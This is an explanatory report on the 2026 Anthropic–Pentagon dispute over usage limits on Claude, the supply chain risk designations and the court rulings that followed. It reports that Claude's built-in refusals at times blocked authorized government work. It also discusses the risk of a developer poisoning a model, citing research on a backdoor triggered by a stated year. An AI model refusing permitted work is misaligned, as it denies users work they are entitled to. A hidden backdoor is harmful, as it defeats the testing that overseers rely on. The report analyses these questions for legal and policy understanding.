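Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. Its objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Amodei wrote that today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets on their own, and that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and thought they might be critical to national defense. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but according to Amodei, the Pentagon did not accept the offer.

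One reply is that the military tests its own weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has required since 2012 that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. If Claude is as unreliable as Anthropic believes, testing should show this, and the Pentagon should decline to use it.

But the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, which it can revise without asking Congress, and it does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Tests can also miss the rare failures that matter most in combat, and a commander who is losing a battle may accept a risk that looked unacceptable beforehand. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but the Pentagon knows more about how dangerous it might be not to use Claude, for example if troops react too slowly to a swarm of drones. Each side therefore claimed authority over a decision with only part of the relevant knowledge.

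Anthropic argued that surveillance law has not kept up with the technology. Congress and the courts wrote many privacy rules when learning much about one person took a great deal of work. An agency could buy records on millions of Americans but did not have enough analysts to study them all. AI removes that practical limit while the law stays the same, so "any lawful use" covers much more than it did when Congress last considered the question.

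This is a good reason to change the law. It also weakens the Pentagon's position, because Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal does not cover Amodei's example of buying the data, which is legal. But Anthropic has a weaker case here than it does on weapons, because it has expert knowledge of what its models can do but no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have. Amodei noted that members of both parties in Congress oppose the purchases. Until Congress bans them, a company that prohibits the practice is enforcing a rule that legislators have considered but not adopted.

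Anthropic does not need special authority to refuse a sale. A supplier may decline to take part in what it considers a violation of fundamental rights, as long as the customer is free to go elsewhere, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so. The case against Anthropic was strongest while Claude had no equal on classified networks, because the Pentagon then had no practical alternative. It has weakened as the Pentagon has brought in other models.

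Anthropic also said that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had not affected any government mission. If that is right, by February they had barely hindered the Pentagon and had given the public little protection, since they had not stopped anything. The two sides were fighting over future uses and over what the next developer would ask for.

### Other reported reasons

Officials publicly justified the exclusion by citing the chain of command and the danger to operations. Reporters and Anthropic's chief executive described several other reasons.

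The best-documented motive is anger at Amodei's publicity. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that his February 26 statement infuriated Pentagon officials. They thought he was showing off his virtue to Anthropic employees upset about Venezuela and to engineers at rival companies, and that if he had only wanted to leave, he should have done it quietly. This account fits the complaint in Michael's memo about Anthropic's conduct "through the press", though unnamed sources can be wrong about a motive.

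The same officials worried that the statement could "poison the well" for the Pentagon's dealings with other AI companies. If engineers elsewhere had pressed their employers to demand similar limits, Hegseth's January directive would have become much harder to carry out. A harsh penalty for Anthropic would discourage such pressure. The officials' worry was reported, but it is only an inference that they chose the designation to make an example of the company.

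Axios also offered a more ordinary explanation, that the designation was a "very blunt force tool" but arguably the best one available for keeping other contractors from building Claude into military software. An agency that wants a product out of its systems needs some way to reach its suppliers. That need could justify the letter Anthropic received on March 4, but not Hegseth's post, which went several steps beyond what the designation required.

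The administration was openly hostile to Anthropic. Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs" in the order itself. In January, Hegseth had attacked "woke AI" while announcing that the military would use xAI's Grok, and Semafor reported that he was referring to Anthropic. But hostility does not explain the timing well. Officials had disliked Anthropic for most of 2025 but kept buying from it, and they acted when it refused a contract term. Their dislike could more easily explain why they went so far beyond canceling the contract.

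Within hours of the February 27 announcements, Amodei wrote to employees that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company, unlike its rivals, had not donated to Trump or flattered him. After the message leaked on March 4, he apologized for its tone, called it out of date and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". The message is weak evidence of the administration's motives, because Amodei was a party to the dispute and later largely withdrew the accusation.

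### Removing Claude from Pentagon systems

The removal took longer than the 180 days the order allowed, which ended on September 2. In mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). Hegseth said that weekend that the Pentagon had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever". On September 10, Michael put the share moved at about 90% for classified systems and expected to finish by the end of the month. He said Palantir's work, including Maven, had switched months earlier. On October 5, the BBC reported the Pentagon's statement that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

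The Pentagon used Claude for about seven months after Hegseth declared it a risk, including through much of a war. This counts against any claim that the danger was immediate. It is consistent with a slower danger, because removing a model from targeting software in the first week of a war could have caused the kind of failure officials said they feared. Amodei had made the same point for Anthropic when he offered to support the transition.

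It is hard to judge how much performance the Pentagon lost. Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. But he had argued for the exclusion, so he had an interest in calling it a success.

Another official told Vincent that they could use a personal Claude subscription at home to do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government computers. But the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, did not let staff build agents or connect a model to their email, and those restrictions could account for most of the difference, whichever company's model it used.

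The exclusion remains in force while the litigation continues. A California judge ruled against it in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld it in September. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably agree to rehear the case.

### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

The direct loss was small. The Pentagon contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $14 billion in February. Contracts with all government agencies also bring in less than 1% of annual revenue, according to the company's IPO prospectus, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

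The indirect loss could be much larger and is harder to measure. Contractors that used Claude in military products had to replace it, most prominently Palantir, which had built it into Maven. Others had to separate their Pentagon work from their other uses of Claude. Companies with no military business could also wonder whether a supplier the president had attacked would still be reliable in a year. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

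Anthropic is more cautious in its prospectus than in its statements about its lawsuits. It warns that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company also warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, and could harm its reputation however the litigation ends, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A prospectus lists risks so that investors cannot later claim they were not warned. These passages confirm that Anthropic's lawyers considered the danger serious, but they do not estimate any loss.

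Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by about the start of June, according to Particle News. This growth does not disprove the company's claim that it lost business, since revenue might have grown faster without the exclusion. But demand was so strong that Anthropic was short of computing power, so some of the customers it lost may have made room for others who were waiting. In that case, Anthropic lost less revenue than the canceled deals were worth.

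At least one investor, the venture capital firm 1789 Capital, abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The firm is associated with Donald Trump Jr. Some accounts blame the Pentagon dispute for its withdrawal, while NeoFeed, a Brazilian business site, links it to Anthropic's open support for AI regulation. Anthropic still raised $65 billion in late spring, at a valuation of about $965 billion.

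Semafor reported that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House, including the one over autonomous weapons, had strengthened its reputation for safety among the engineers it was trying to recruit. Pentagon officials had suspected Amodei of trying to appeal to them. The gain in reputation does not prove that he was, but it made refusing the government's terms less of a sacrifice for Anthropic than the threats alone would suggest. A developer that was growing more slowly, or that got more of its revenue from government contracts, would have found it much harder to refuse.

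By May the White House was moving toward letting Anthropic back in, because its most advanced models were "too powerful to ignore", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) put it, and several agencies wanted access to Mythos. Anthropic has committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific research.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke publicly about Anthropic in early September. A day later, Michael wrote on X that the Pentagon and the defense industry still considered the company a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

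## The two court rulings on the exclusion

Anthropic sued the government in two courts on March 9, 2026, because the Pentagon had excluded it under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished the company for its public statements. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. The facts were largely the same in both cases, but the laws define risk differently. The Washington court also accepted the argument that a company's control over how its model behaves can itself be the danger, which matters to every AI developer.

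### Two laws and two routes to court

Hegseth made both determinations on March 3. A company can challenge a Section 3252 designation in a federal trial court. Anthropic did so in the Northern District of California, where it could also challenge Trump's order and Hegseth's post on X. A supplier excluded under FASCSA must file directly in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) within 60 days of the notice, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

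| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary of defense or of a military department | The head of any executive agency |
| The risk | "An adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage information technology, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
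| Advice needed first | Consultation with procurement or other officials, plus an intelligence risk assessment under Pentagon rules | A joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to object, which the agency can postpone in an emergency |
| Milder measures | The secretary must find that none are reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |

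Neither court had much precedent to follow. Lawfare, a site on national security law, identified only one earlier public use of either law, in September 2025.

The definitions of risk mattered a great deal. One refers to an "adversary" who "subverts" a system, which sounds like an enemy working in secret, while another refers to "any person" who "manipulates" a product, which could, on a broad reading, include an American supplier acting openly.

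### The retaliation finding in California

Lin first ruled on March 26, when she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case continues. The injunction suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. The Pentagon remained free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay.

By July both sides agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, according to Parloff, who followed the hearing for Lawfare. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

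To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government argued that the matter was only a contract negotiation and involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been debating how far the government should use advanced AI, which is a public question even when it comes up in a negotiation. The government did not dispute that its measures could deter speech.

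The best evidence of motive was in the Pentagon's own file. In his memo, Michael described how a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" became an "unacceptable national security threat". He gave four reasons:

- Anthropic insisted on terms that went beyond the law.
- It asked for an approval role in operations.
- It became hostile in the press.
- Its leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

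Because Michael listed the press statements as a separate reason, the government could hardly argue that they played no part. But the other three reasons had little to do with public speech, so the memo alone does not show that the statements were decisive.

Lin found that the government had not proved it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Anthropic's limits had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute reached the press. The government's lawyers cited an email from Michael as evidence that trust had already broken down, but in that email he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

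Lin also relied on a government filing which argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. She took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have prevented the company's exclusion. This inference is open to question, because signing would have given officials less reason to suspect Anthropic, even if it remained technically able to alter a model.

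The government's best evidence is Hegseth's ultimatum, which threatened the designation two days before Amodei published his refusal. This suggests that a private refusal might also have led to a designation. Lin answered that the dispute was already public by then. Amodei had discussed it with *The New York Times* on February 12, and Hegseth raised a designation only after the press coverage began.

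Lin's interpretation of the two announcements is also debatable. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and she took this to mean public pressure. But Trump then complained about the company's terms of service, so he may have meant the contract demand.

Lin is more convincing on the size of the government's response. Anthropic's refusal of a Pentagon contract term does not explain a permanent ban at agencies with no military role, let alone a boycott covering contractors' private business. Officials also announced the punishment on social media before making the findings the law requires. Lin concluded that they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

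Courts normally give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer. Lin held that this rule did not apply because a customer has no power to ban dealings between two private companies. She added that Anthropic would have won even if the rule had applied. At the hearing, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

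### Why the security rationale failed in California

In his memo, Michael warned mainly that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with a technical account that the government did not dispute. Once a model is running on Pentagon systems, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it off, and the model does not change by itself. An update requires a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test with prompts that resemble real tasks before they approve it.

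The government then changed its argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude by hiding a flaw in it.

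Poisoning is technically possible. In 2024, Anthropic's own researchers trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt gave a particular year. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior, and testing might miss such a trigger.

Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would fail, though she did not hold that testing always works. She also found no emergency, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. Any software supplier could hide a flaw in an update, so the risk was not specific to Anthropic. That left the Pentagon's distrust of the company, much of which the Pentagon attributed to Anthropic's questions and public statements.

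One of the government's two other pieces of evidence came from a meeting in December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders apparently said that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. This was the "approval role" in Michael's memo. The offer was more flexible than a flat ban, but an officer who has to telephone a company during a battle has good reason to object.

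The other was a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive, who had questioned a supplier about Claude's use in an operation. The company took no action. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use.

Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, which she read as covering hidden sabotage rather than an openly stated contract position. If a stubborn negotiator counted as a potential adversary, the statute would barely limit the secretary's power.

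The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth said that no milder measure was available, but the file contained no evidence that anyone had considered one, and his letters to Congress discussed none. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision.

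Lin found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before it was excluded. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". That court held that the government must normally warn a company before giving it such a label and shutting it out of contracts. With a warning, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to Claude.

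Lin voided the designation and Hegseth's announcement, and permanently barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some of its claims against individual agencies.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agreed that invoking national security should not exempt a decision from review, and that a company may criticize the government and refuse to do business with it. His objection is a serious one against the part of the ruling on the Pentagon's own systems, but it does not justify a ban at civilian agencies.

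### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion therefore stayed in force while Lin's injunction suspended the other measures.

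The judges agreed to hear the case quickly. At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's worry that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao's description of it as "a fundamental black box", both of which apply to every large language model.

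The Pentagon reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on June 3. Anthropic then filed a second petition in case the new decision had replaced the original one, as Foretek reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). The court joined the two petitions. After Lin's August ruling, the government told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions" under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

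In the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and another from former military leaders. Thayer's was the only outside brief that supported the Pentagon. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, nevertheless ruled for the Pentagon on September 25.

Katsas had to decide whether FASCSA covers the risk Claude posed. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Katsas pointed to the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. He concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk in its continued use of Claude, directly or through contractors.

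Katsas also held that balancing the competing risks was up to the president and the secretary, not judges. Using an AI model that may refuse orders is dangerous, but so is losing one of the best models available. Deference is easiest to defend on this point, because a court has no obvious way to compare these dangers, and harder to defend on the meaning of the statute, which judges ordinarily decide.

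On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favored more regulation of AI. This does not fully answer Lin, who relied mainly on Anthropic's public statements about the contract dispute. Even if the government did not care about the company's views on regulation, it could still have punished Anthropic for Amodei's statement of February 26.

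The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. But the Pentagon kept using Claude for months, which makes it harder to see why the department could not have given the usual 30 days' notice first.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), she argued that FASCSA covers suppliers who might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She read the law's history as concerning hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

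Henderson's interpretation fits the surrounding words, since sabotage, malicious functions and data theft are all hostile acts. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of such a list as covering acts of the same kind. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in FASCSA after using "an adversary" in the older law. But "any person" only describes who can create the risk, not what that person has to do.

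### Model design as a supply chain risk

The majority accepted that the Pentagon had reason to fear Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorized tasks, and this is the most important part of its decision for AI safety. Michael had first warned of a remote shutdown, which Anthropic could not carry out, but every major developer trains its models to refuse certain requests.

The argument starts from the fact that Anthropic decides through training what Claude will and won't do. Some refusals had already obstructed government work. Anthropic had also just insisted on two limits that the Pentagon rejected, and it might build them into its next model, so that changing the contract would not remove them. A targeting system that refuses a lawful order can fail as badly as one an enemy has sabotaged. On this reasoning, the developer's control over the design creates a risk that it will "manipulate"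 the product and disrupt its use.

The factual premises are plausible but weakly supported. The main refusal incident that the government cited in California was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and involved the commercial version of Claude. The military used a different version, and Lin found that government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over usage limits. Anthropic had also kept its two limits in a contract and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, which does not suggest that it planned to enforce the limits secretly.

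Still, the Pentagon could have had concerns about the supplier without suspecting a secret plan. A developer that sincerely believes Claude is unsafe for autonomous weapons might openly train the next version to refuse such work. It might also make the model more cautious about violence in general, causing refusals that nobody intended. Even Lawfare's analysis, which found serious legal problems with the designation, accepted that Claude raised some concerns about the supplier's reliability.

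The legal step is weaker. A product can fail to meet its buyer's needs without anyone manipulating it, and when the seller discloses a limit, the buyer normally chooses it along with the product. If an army buys trucks with a speed limiter, it may regret the purchase, but few people would call the limiter sabotage. AI differs in that neither side can list every request a model will refuse. This is a reason to test the model thoroughly and perhaps to reject it, but it does not show that the developer has done something comparable to stealing data.

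The argument is also too broad. If control over design is enough to justify exclusion, an agency could exclude any of Anthropic's competitors, which also train their models to refuse requests. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The majority would presumably answer that Anthropic's record set it apart, because it had rejected the Pentagon's term and questioned an operation. But most of that record exists because Anthropic was open about its limits. A competitor that quietly trained the same limits into its model would pose at least as great a danger in combat and leave less evidence of it.

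FASCSA also requires a finding that milder measures are not reasonably available. The Pentagon could measure how often a model refuses realistic military prompts, ask for a version without particular refusals, or keep a second supplier ready. Refusals are generally easier to find than hidden flaws because they are visible when they happen, although tests cannot cover every wartime situation. These options make it harder to argue that exclusion was necessary, though they do not prove that it was unreasonable.

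Suppose a developer trains its model not to help anyone make a dangerous virus more contagious, and a government laboratory needs such help for lawful defensive research. Under the majority's interpretation, the agency could treat this safeguard as a supply chain risk because the developer designed the model to refuse an authorized task, even if the safeguard protects the public when everybody else uses the model.

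The holding has limits, however:

- It concerns what the government buys. It does not stop a developer from training safeguards into a model or selling that model to others.
- It allows an agency to exclude a supplier but does not require it to. The agency head must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security.
- It upholds one decision on one record, which included a contract dispute as well as refusals. A developer that accepted the government's terms and fixed unwanted refusals would have a stronger case.
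- It interprets FASCSA only. A court could still read Section 3252 as Lin did, because that law requires an "adversary".

The decision also applies more broadly than an ordinary appeals court ruling because only the D.C. Circuit reviews FASCSA exclusions. Appeals courts often disagree with each other about other federal statutes, but the D.C. Circuit's interpretation of this one applies to every agency and supplier in the country unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

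CCIA, whose members sell technology to the government, argues that the decision lets more activities count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA has an interest in narrow exclusion powers, but contractors do have reason to be uncertain, because the majority did not need to decide how many refusals would justify exclusion.

### The two rulings side by side

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
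|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation | The FASCSA designation |
| Main statutory question | Might an "adversary" sabotage or subvert a national security system? | Might "any person" manipulate the technology the Pentagon uses? |
| Claude's past refusals | A problem in a commercial model that Anthropic helped fix | Evidence that built-in limits can block government work |
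| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Prompt and fair |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the two courts reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the angry public announcements and the boycott, which were the best evidence of retaliation and the hardest measures to justify. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a formal decision about the Pentagon's own supply chain. A government can have good grounds for removing a product from its weapons systems and still break the law by trying to drive the seller out of unrelated markets.

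The two rulings are difficult to reconcile on two points. The same officials made both designations on the same day during the same dispute, so it would be odd if they had retaliated in one and not the other. The courts also disagree about whether the Pentagon could wait until after acting to hear Anthropic's objections.

Lin's ruling allows civilian agencies to use Claude but doesn't require them to. It also protects defense contractors that use Claude outside their Pentagon work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Because FASCSA covers information technology generally, voiding the narrower Section 3252 designation makes little practical difference inside the Pentagon.

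Contractors may go further than the law requires. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that uses Claude across its business might find stopping cheaper than proving that none of its Pentagon work depends on Claude. The D.C. ruling could then cause some of the same harm as the boycott that Lin struck down.

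### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had let the Pentagon act without hearing the company first, and had overlooked straightforward evidence of retaliation. A majority of those judges must agree to a rehearing, and they rarely do. They normally grant one only when a decision conflicts with earlier ones or raises an exceptionally important question.

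The Hesai decision helps Anthropic on the first of these grounds, because the same court required advance notice there five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic. The government can reply that FASCSA, unlike the law in the Hesai case, has its own emergency procedure.

Anthropic may have a stronger argument about the meaning of the statute. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. No other appeals court can correct a mistake about FASCSA, so the full court has more reason to check the panel's interpretation.

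One argument against a rehearing is that judges have good reason to be cautious about overriding the military's choice of technology, and the panel had a specific record to support its conclusion. A rehearing might also change little in practice. By Michael's account, the Pentagon had already moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September, and a court is unlikely to order it to switch back. But a victory would still matter to contractors that want to use Claude and to other developers whose safeguards an agency might dislike.

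Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because, in three major cases since 2018, it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. Democratic presidents also appointed most of its active judges, although Henderson's dissent shows that doubts about the exclusion are not limited to Democratic appointees. Three cases are a small sample, and the court may be more reluctant to intervene in a dispute about weapons and war.

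In California, the Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal against the March injunction, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any appeal against the August ruling would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If the government won there, Trump's order to civilian agencies could take effect again. If Anthropic won its rehearing at the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon would lose its remaining legal basis for keeping Claude out of contractors' work, but could still refuse to buy it.

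The rehearing petition was still pending in late November. Unless the full court grants it, the September decision stands, and a developer's power to decide what its model refuses remains a lawful ground for excluding the developer from Pentagon systems.

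## The terms other developers accepted, and the rule that followed

Between February and April 2026, three of Anthropic's competitors agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. One of them, OpenAI, reached its agreement on the day Trump announced Anthropic's exclusion and obtained limits that resemble those Anthropic had refused to drop. In June, Trump made the Pentagon's position the policy for every national security agency. The General Services Administration (GSA) had meanwhile proposed something similar for civilian contracts, then largely backed down.

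The pressure on these companies began before the exclusion. A Pentagon program early in the year required AI developers to renegotiate their contracts, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*. On February 19, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that a senior official was confident OpenAI and Google would accept "all lawful use", but people familiar with the talks were far less sure. Musk's xAI accepted that standard by February 23, four days before Trump and Hegseth acted, so the exclusion cannot explain its decision.

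The exclusion showed OpenAI and Google how a refusal could hurt them, but it also strengthened their bargaining position. Claude had been the only model on the military's classified networks, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), so the Pentagon suddenly needed replacements.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI published extracts from its contract on February 28 in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company named three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. Anthropic had insisted on the first two.

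OpenAI's contract opens with the Pentagon's term that the military may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. A similar condition applies to other high-stakes decisions. For intelligence work, the original text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with a list of existing laws and orders.

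OpenAI said that its protection did not rest on these words alone, because it had kept several means of enforcing them:

- The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI does not supply copies for "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone.
- OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the layers of safeguards around the model. It can run classifiers and update them.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
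- OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it.

The company argued that this made its agreement stronger than Anthropic's, because other developers had weakened their technical safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. That fairly describes Anthropic's position, because its limits were only a contractual promise.

Critics objected to the vague wording. A ban on "unconstrained" monitoring still allows monitoring with a few constraints, and a promise to follow surveillance law doesn't prevent surveillance that the law permits. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additions, which OpenAI published on March 2. They bar intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and record the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals",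 including by using personal data bought from companies.

OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The contract language OpenAI quoted does not include this assurance. The additions did not persuade The Intercept (2026), which wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week had raised more questions about how far the company would go along with the government.

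### Do OpenAI's limits go beyond existing law?

The contract wording on weapons prohibits autonomous use only where a law or policy already requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's exception would have prohibited using current models in such weapons, even where the directive allowed it.

OpenAI replied that a later change in the rules would not matter, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published extracts only partly support this. They cite the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, when describing the testing a weapon system must undergo, but the sentence about human control refers to law, regulation or policy without giving a date. The difference became important in June, when Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. If the new version requires less human control,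 OpenAI and the Pentagon could reasonably disagree about which version governs the contract.

The restriction to the cloud strengthens OpenAI's weapons limit, because a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link needs a model on board, and OpenAI does not supply one. But OpenAI goes too far in treating this as proof that its models cannot power an autonomous weapon. A model in a data center could choose targets and send them to any weapon that still has a connection, and only the classifiers, the staff and the contract would be there to prevent it.

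On surveillance, the March 2 wording goes beyond the law. It covers the legal purchase of Americans' personal data, which was Amodei's example of what "any lawful use" would permit. In one respect it is broader than what Anthropic asked for, because it covers any deliberate surveillance of Americans, while Anthropic objected only to mass surveillance.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave a gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to search purchased phone location data for foreign agents, and the data also covers 200,000 Americans. The analyst did not set out to track those Americans, but the model has processed all their movements. A classifier that reads one request at a time would have trouble distinguishing this search from a prohibited one.

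Neither company had the stronger agreement in every respect. Anthropic had clear prohibitions but no way to enforce them. OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker, but OpenAI says it has real technical control. The value of that control depends on details OpenAI has not described, such as what its cleared staff can see and whether they can stop a use they object to.

The amendment is also awkward for the Pentagon, which had told Anthropic that it would accept no limits beyond the law, then accepted one from OpenAI three days after the exclusion. An official could answer that the Pentagon was only recording its own understanding of a shared rule, which does not give a supplier a veto. That distinction is real but small, since Anthropic could presumably have signed a sentence that began the same way.

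Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, gave a different account of the talks. He wrote on X that the contracts refer to existing legal authorities and include "certain mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". He said OpenAI and xAI had accepted this compromise and Anthropic had rejected it, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. But Lewin was describing the terms before March 2, which lacked the language on purchased data, so his account does not show that Anthropic rejected the deal OpenAI ended up with.

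OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply chain risk designation, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. It also said it signed partly to "de-escalate" the dispute. But the agreement probably weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because it gave the Pentagon another supplier when it most needed one.

### xAI and Google

Much less is known about the other two agreements. A defense official confirmed to Axios that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for Grok in classified systems. xAI was also the only leading developer to bid fully in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets.

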